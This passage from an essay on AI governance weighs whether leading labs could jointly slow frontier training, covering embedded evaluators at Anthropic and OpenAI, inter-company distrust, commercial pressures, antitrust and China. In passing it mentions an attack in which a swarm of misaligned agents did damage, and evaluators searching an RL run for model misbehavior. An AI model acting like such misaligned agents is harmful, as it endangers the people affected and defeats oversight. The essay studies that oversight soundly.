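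Further details are in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Six METR employees | Staff of Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| How long | Ongoing, under Amodei's commitment | Pilots, including four months for Apollo and six weeks for Transluce |
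| What they can see | Internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | What each assessment needs, such as unreleased models, source code and training data |
| What they can publish | Their findings, without a veto. Anthropic can require redactions in set categories and decides what belongs in them. | In Apollo's case, two reports. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. |

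Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of partners and hopes the pilot will lead to something fuller, but concluded that it does not provide the employee-like access Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that AI safety researchers think the pilot falls far short. OpenAI presented it as a way to meet its commitments under the White House accord, which called for less.

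In its first alignment assessment at OpenAI, METR will look for misbehavior in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and it can set its own priorities within that run. This narrower scope would matter a great deal in a pacing agreement, because a lab that wanted to exceed the limit would do it in some other run, so an inspector would need a complete list of what the lab's chips are doing.

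Anthropic's arrangement has a different weakness. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

This motive is reasonable and may even be good for safety. But in a pact, those other developers are the ones who need convincing. OpenAI would want to see the data showing how fast Anthropic is moving, but the same data could help OpenAI move faster. So OpenAI would have to accept METR's word instead, and it might do so more readily because METR is also working inside OpenAI.

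### Evaluators without power to punish

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Karpf objects that those supervisors are there because the government requires it, and that such monitoring fails without the threat of very large fines. He also asks who will pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so evaluators who earn a fifth of that may soon apply to work there. Karpf thinks the better comparison is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before its collapse.

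Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, isn't really independent, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some lab staff. The rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify people with ties that close.

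METR's conduct is some evidence against the charge of capture. According to Bot Mutiny, it took no payment from Anthropic for the October assessment, though it accepted free use of the company's models. It has also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, in an amended S-1 securities filing, Anthropic said it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It cited what it expected from future models, so it is unclear whether METR's criticism played any part.

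The complaint about punishment is less damaging to a pact than it seems, because in the game evaluators can supply *p*, the chance of catching a cheater, while the other labs supply *F*, the punishment, by starting to race again. METR would have to find the violation and be free to report it quickly, but it wouldn't have to fine anyone. OpenAI's principle that a company should have time to fix problems before publication makes sense for a security flaw, but it could give a cheater several more weeks of progress.

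Gyges's point about revocable authority is more serious, because a lab that planned to cheat could first send the evaluators home. Its rivals would notice, but they couldn't tell whether it was hiding a violation or had a minor dispute with METR, such as one over laptops. A pact could address this by making the removal of evaluators a violation in itself.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on real decisions. Companies that choose their own evaluators may also pick lenient ones. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four evaluators, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

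Anthropic has proposed rules that would address some of this. The Decoder reports that the rules would require large developers to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them, and that a rating and assignment system would stop developers from choosing a lenient one. Anthropic also aims to publish ideas by mid-December 2026 for how government could back such evaluators, according to EconoTimes. If a law required every lab to admit the evaluators, no lab could turn them away, and the labs wouldn't have to negotiate access with one another.

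### Distrust between the companies

Several of the people who would have to trust one another have fallen out before. Amodei and other founders of Anthropic left OpenAI around the end of 2020 after disagreements about its direction. Musk, who helped found OpenAI, sued the company and Altman in 2024, alleging that they had betrayed its mission. OpenAI's board briefly removed Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it.

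Relations had not improved by 2026. In February, Anthropic ran Super Bowl advertisements that mocked the idea of ads in chatbots, and Altman called them "clearly dishonest". At a summit in New Delhi the same month, Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei stood side by side in a line of leaders holding hands, but did not hold each other's. That moment proves little, but Altman's accusation of dishonesty is directly relevant to whether he would believe a promise from Amodei to stop a training run.

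The companies have sometimes worked together anyway. In August 2025, WIRED reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. Anthropic said OpenAI's staff had broken its terms of service, but that it would still allow access for safety evaluations. The two companies published the results of testing each other's models that month. Distrust didn't prevent this project, but neither company had much to lose from it. In a slowdown, a lab could lose its position in the industry by trusting a rival that didn't slow down.

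Each company's treatment of its own promises is probably better evidence than personal dislike. Altman promised in September to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, and nine weeks later OpenAI announced something narrower. OpenAI has reason to be wary too, because in February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee in advance that its safeguards were adequate. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that it made little sense to keep such commitments alone while competitors pressed ahead. This is a collective action problem, and a rival could reasonably ask whether Anthropic would treat a joint promise the same way.

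Altman has expressed more confidence in public. Three days after Amodei's essay, he said he was "very confident" in the industry's ability to develop AI safely, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman ‘Confident’ Industry Can Police AI Safety* (2026). But he was arguing that companies can police themselves, so he would be unlikely to say he distrusted the others.

Antitrust law may make trust harder to build. Cotra writes that it is "very tough socially and legally" to share detailed information privately with competitors, so researchers at different labs learn about one another's safety work mainly from public reports, which often leave out the useful details. She adds that people have tried exchanging evidence privately between labs and found it very difficult. She doesn't say how much of the difficulty is legal. To the extent that it is, an exemption for safety conversations could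 give each lab a better idea of how the others behave, which could help a later pact even if the exemption didn't cover the pact.

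## Commercial and strategic reasons not to cooperate

A lab that trusted its rivals and faced no antitrust risk might still refuse to slow down, because it could lose customers. Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers only agreements, so the decisions a lab makes on its own are the clearest evidence of what it will give up for safety.

### What labs have done alone

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced that it was slowing model development. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons: the Hugging Face incident and early signs that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking in OpenAI's safety policy. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also moved resources to safety work. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy and kept its largest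 planned run on hold, according to *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

Altman said the pause would affect later releases, not the next one. OpenAI had launched Astra by September 11, less than four weeks after the announcement.

In September OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable model. It revealed this on November 30 and said the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report. That disadvantage is hard to verify. Siddiqui reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026) that OpenAI was so short of computing power in September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. Chips that aren't training a model can often serve customers, so OpenAI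 may have lost less by pausing then than at other times. As 刘 notes, some people online also suspected that labs might cite safety to explain training runs that had gone badly. Outsiders can't easily distinguish such cases from pauses made for safety.

Anthropic's delay is easier to interpret because no accident forced it. On November 30, Amodei said the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. The company will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models.

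Anthropic has also held back finished products, pausing the general release of new frontier models until it has better classifiers (programs that detect misuse), according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). More than 100 employees, including several senior leaders of capabilities research, are moving to safety and security work.

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart. But the delay is small compared with how much Anthropic's progress has sped up. If METR's central estimate is right and Anthropic's models have been improving 1.9 times as fast as before, the company would have to stop improving them for about 47 percent of the year, or almost 25 weeks, to bring its average back to the old pace. Anthropic could also keep improving models it has already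 pretrained while it delays pretraining.

The announcement doesn't seem to have hurt Anthropic with investors, either. The company had gone public 11 days earlier, raising $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. Its shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Other news may have caused the rise, and investors might react differently to a six-month delay.

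Two of the leading labs have slowed down without an agreement, but only for weeks at a time and on terms they set themselves. Neither Google nor SpaceXAI appears to have announced a comparable delay. Google DeepMind credited a leap in Gemini's abilities to the use of AI to improve AI. The next day, Amodei asked Congress to limit how fast AI can improve AI.

Labs have also become less cautious on their own, which antitrust law can't explain. In 2025, The Decoder mentioned reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4.

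### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Since April 2025, OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The clause drew criticism when it appeared (Fortune, 2025). In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

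Anthropic adopted a similar clause in October 2024, which allowed it to lower its safeguards if a less careful rival was already creating the same danger. According to TIME, its February 2026 policy dropped the earlier pledge on guaranteed safeguards but committed the company to matching or surpassing competitors' safety efforts. The policy also committed Anthropic to delaying development if its leaders believed both that the company was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

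If every lab had a clause like OpenAI's, the least careful lab could weaken safeguards across the industry. One lab might release a dangerous model with poor protections, a second might relax its own rules in response, and a third might then cite the second to justify doing the same. OpenAI's conditions should slow that process, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. Under a promise to delay like Anthropic's, a lab that thinks it is in second place has no duty to wait, so if two labs each believed the other was ahead, neither would have to delay.

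Fear of Section 1 doesn't explain why these policies mention rivals, since each company wrote its own policy. The companies evidently expect to fall behind if they are much stricter than their competitors, or think that being strict would achieve little if others carried on. Kaplan gave much the same explanation when Anthropic dropped its pledge.

### The money at stake

OpenAI's revenue was $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and its operating loss was $12.3 billion, or about $135 million a day. Revenue had grown 18 percent in one quarter, a rate that would nearly double it in a year, but 刘 reports that some investors were disappointed because Anthropic was growing much faster. Anthropic's revenue was over $11.5 billion in the same quarter, and by the end of July it had reached a rate of more than $65 billion a year.

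OpenAI loses so much money that it needs investors to keep believing in its next model. Anthropic depends on investors less, since it has had two consecutive profitable quarters, but Karpf points out that it has advertised a potential market of $30 trillion. Investors who bought shares on that basis will expect rapid growth. Fortune reported in October that Anthropic's founders and a trust hold most of the voting power, so these investors can't easily vote to speed up development. But they can sell their shares, which would hurt employees who own stock and make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money again.

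Labs also sign large contracts for computing power years in advance. Anthropic agreed to a $10 billion deal with a cloud start-up in August. If a lab under such a contract stops training, it may still have to pay for the chips, and it has to find another profitable use for them.

A rough calculation suggests that a lab could lose more by slowing down alone than by being sued over a joint slowdown. At $65 billion a year, Anthropic earns about $7.5 billion in six weeks. If a six-week delay cost it a tenth of that because some customers moved to a rival with a newer model, it would lose $750 million. In the earlier invented example of a lawsuit over a joint slowdown, expected damages were $268 million for a lab with a 20 percent chance of losing.

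The comparison changes if the labs slow down jointly. Fewer customers would leave, because the other leading labs wouldn't have newer models to offer, but the legal risk would rise from almost nothing to a serious threat. A lab could therefore give antitrust law little weight when deciding alone and a lot of weight when considering a pact.

### China and rivals outside a pact

An American antitrust exemption wouldn't slow a Chinese lab. In a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei used this argument against any slowdown. He wrote that if companies in democratic countries slowed by agreement or by law, authoritarian countries would "simply keep going".

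By September Amodei had changed his mind about slowing down, though not about stopping. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the attack on Hugging Face showed what a swarm of misaligned agents could do. He thought democratic countries could slow down without giving up the American lead.

The size of that lead limits how far American companies could slow down. Amodei says their models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a six-week delay across the whole American industry would use up 12 to 23 percent of the lead. But he also wrote that an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk. A delay that long would exceed the lead, so China would have to slow down too.

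Amodei's answer is to hold China back in other ways. Mowshowitz notes that Amodei supports three bills in Congress to restrict China's access to chips and chipmaking, and agrees with him that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. If American labs slowed down, Chinese labs that copy their models might slow down too, because they would have less to copy. This effect would be smaller if Chinese labs can make most of their progress independently.

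Some people sincerely fear that cooperating would mean losing to China, while others use China as an excuse, and a lab's other choices help show which is true of it. A lab with this fear should spend heavily to stop anyone from stealing its models, because a theft could erase its lead in a day, so the argument is much less convincing from a lab that neglects security. Anthropic says it delayed pretraining partly to prevent such theft, and that it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

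Closer rivals can also undermine a pact. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to wait six months, Meta or SpaceXAI could use the time to catch up and attract their customers. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued that common safety standards would keep more cautious companies from falling behind. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Altman and Brockman want labs to agree on limits, with safeguards in place before each step up.

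According to 凤凰网, the proposal doesn't mention government involvement or explain how anyone would enforce the limits. OpenAI is already a defendant in *Buist*. If its leaders have a private agreement in mind, they don't seem very afraid of antitrust law. They may instead expect governments to set the limits eventually, and publishing a proposal is much safer than signing a pact.

### The suspicion that a slowdown would pay

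Other critics think the leading labs do want to slow down, because it would protect their position. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) argues that the word "frontier" in Amodei's proposal "functions like a moat". The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, 'Regulate Me, Please!'* (2026) asks who would benefit most from the rules Amodei wants. If these critics are right, antitrust law is a real obstacle, and it is preventing the kind of agreement Congress meant it to prevent.

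History gives them some support. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) notes that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, didn't approve a single new major carrier in 40 years. The established airlines had to follow the board's rules, but they faced no new national competitors.

A joint slowdown could also be profitable by letting labs spend less. OpenAI's revenue and operating loss for the second quarter imply costs of about $19 billion. Suppose a joint slowdown let it cut those costs by a tenth, saving $1.9 billion, but it lost a tenth of its revenue, or $670 million, because customers were less impressed with its models. OpenAI would be $1.23 billion better off that quarter. If it made the same cuts alone, it could lose far more revenue to Anthropic. So even a lab that is behind might profit from a joint slowdown, although contracts for computing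 power would limit how quickly it could save money.

Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that his proposals all benefit Anthropic. The government would require the whole industry to adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already carries out, so most of the new expense would fall on its competitors. Quartz saw similarly mixed motives in Amodei's January essay. He described the trillions of dollars at stake in AI as a trap, but Quartz thought the essay also read as "a positioning statement" for his company.

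Amodei replies, as he did in his August post, that his proposals would burden the largest developers most. Lawfare found that he repeatedly asks legislators to spare smaller firms that aren't at the frontier. In November he proposed blocking the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. The lab with the most capable model would usually reach those thresholds first.

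Two of Amodei's other positions support his reply. He opposes a federal law that would stop states from passing stricter rules in most areas, and he doesn't want compliance with new rules to shield companies from lawsuits over harm they cause. A company that mainly wanted protection would have good reason to ask for both the federal law and the shield from lawsuits.

His reply is more convincing about start-ups than about Anthropic's closest rivals. The rules might never apply to a company building small models. But a company that caught up with the leaders would have to follow the rules just as it began to threaten Anthropic, and it might have less money for compliance. Whether that is unfair depends on how dangerous the models are. If a model can help people make biological weapons, its developer should have to test it, even if the company is new.

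### Conduct that would separate the two suspicions

Critics often accuse AI labs both of exaggerating the antitrust problem and of wanting to form a cartel. The Patriot Post's September column *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) told the labs to "stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel". The labs may indeed be exaggerating if they want to do ordinary safety work, but if they want a cartel, the legal problem is real because antitrust law forbids cartels.

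The two suspicions can't both explain the same act, such as Anthropic's request for a waiver. If the request was an excuse, Anthropic didn't want the agreement that the waiver would allow, but it would have to want that agreement if it made the request to protect its position. A critic can still hold one suspicion about Anthropic and the other about OpenAI, or apply them to different projects. For example, a lab might want a joint slowdown and also blame the law for its refusal to share computing power.

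The table compares what a company would probably do if each suspicion were true with what it would do if it sincerely wanted more time for safety.

| Situation | The law is an excuse | The company wants to protect its position | The company wants time for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress offers an exemption with strict conditions | It finds another reason to wait | It asks for looser conditions | It tries to negotiate a pact |
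| It can slow down alone, at a real cost | It carries on | It carries on | It slows down, at least briefly |
| A law would limit leaders but not companies catching up | It supports the law only while the law is unlikely to pass | It opposes the law | It accepts the law |

The most useful test available now is whether a company slows down alone, because if either suspicion were right, we would not expect a company to do so when it stood to lose much. Anthropic's delay is therefore modest evidence against both suspicions. It is only modest because the delay is short and how much the company loses by it is uncertain. OpenAI's pauses are weaker evidence because they followed embarrassing accidents, and a company might pause after an accident just to avoid another one.

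Amodei's support for limits on leaders is also evidence against the second suspicion. But Congress hasn't passed such limits, so Anthropic has given up little so far by his supporting them. His support would be stronger evidence if Anthropic kept backing a bill that was close to passing and would delay Anthropic's next model but not Google's.

### When a lab has good reason not to act alone

A lab may have a sincere safety reason for refusing to pause alone. Suppose it is three months ahead of a less careful rival. It can delay for six weeks and still be ahead, but if it stops for six months, the rival will lead for the last three, and the public might be in more danger than before. A lab in second place also achieves little by pausing, since the leader sets the pace of development.

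We should therefore expect even a sincere lab to slow down alone only briefly, and mostly when it is ahead. Anthropic's six weeks fit that description. We can infer little about its motives from its refusal to pause for a year, because a sincere lab and a greedy one would both refuse.

But this argument assumes that rivals ignore what the lab does, and Amodei himself thinks they often don't. He describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company adopts a good practice and others copy it to compete for staff and customers. When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates tell them this.

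If he is right, a company that acts alone can do more than change which company leads. He argues that this works best for the leading company, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad trade-off, since Anthropic's safety practices are still inadequate and a company in second place can also set an example.

The Race to the Top is more plausible for practices that delay a company by a few weeks than for a long pause. OpenAI copied at least part of Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. A rival that copied a one-year pause would give up far more, and might prefer to keep going and take the lead.

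A lab's refusal to take smaller steps is therefore more revealing than its refusal to pause. It can test its own models for longer, publish more of its safety research, or let an outside auditor delay a release by up to two weeks. A lab with a lead of several months wouldn't lose it by doing any of these.
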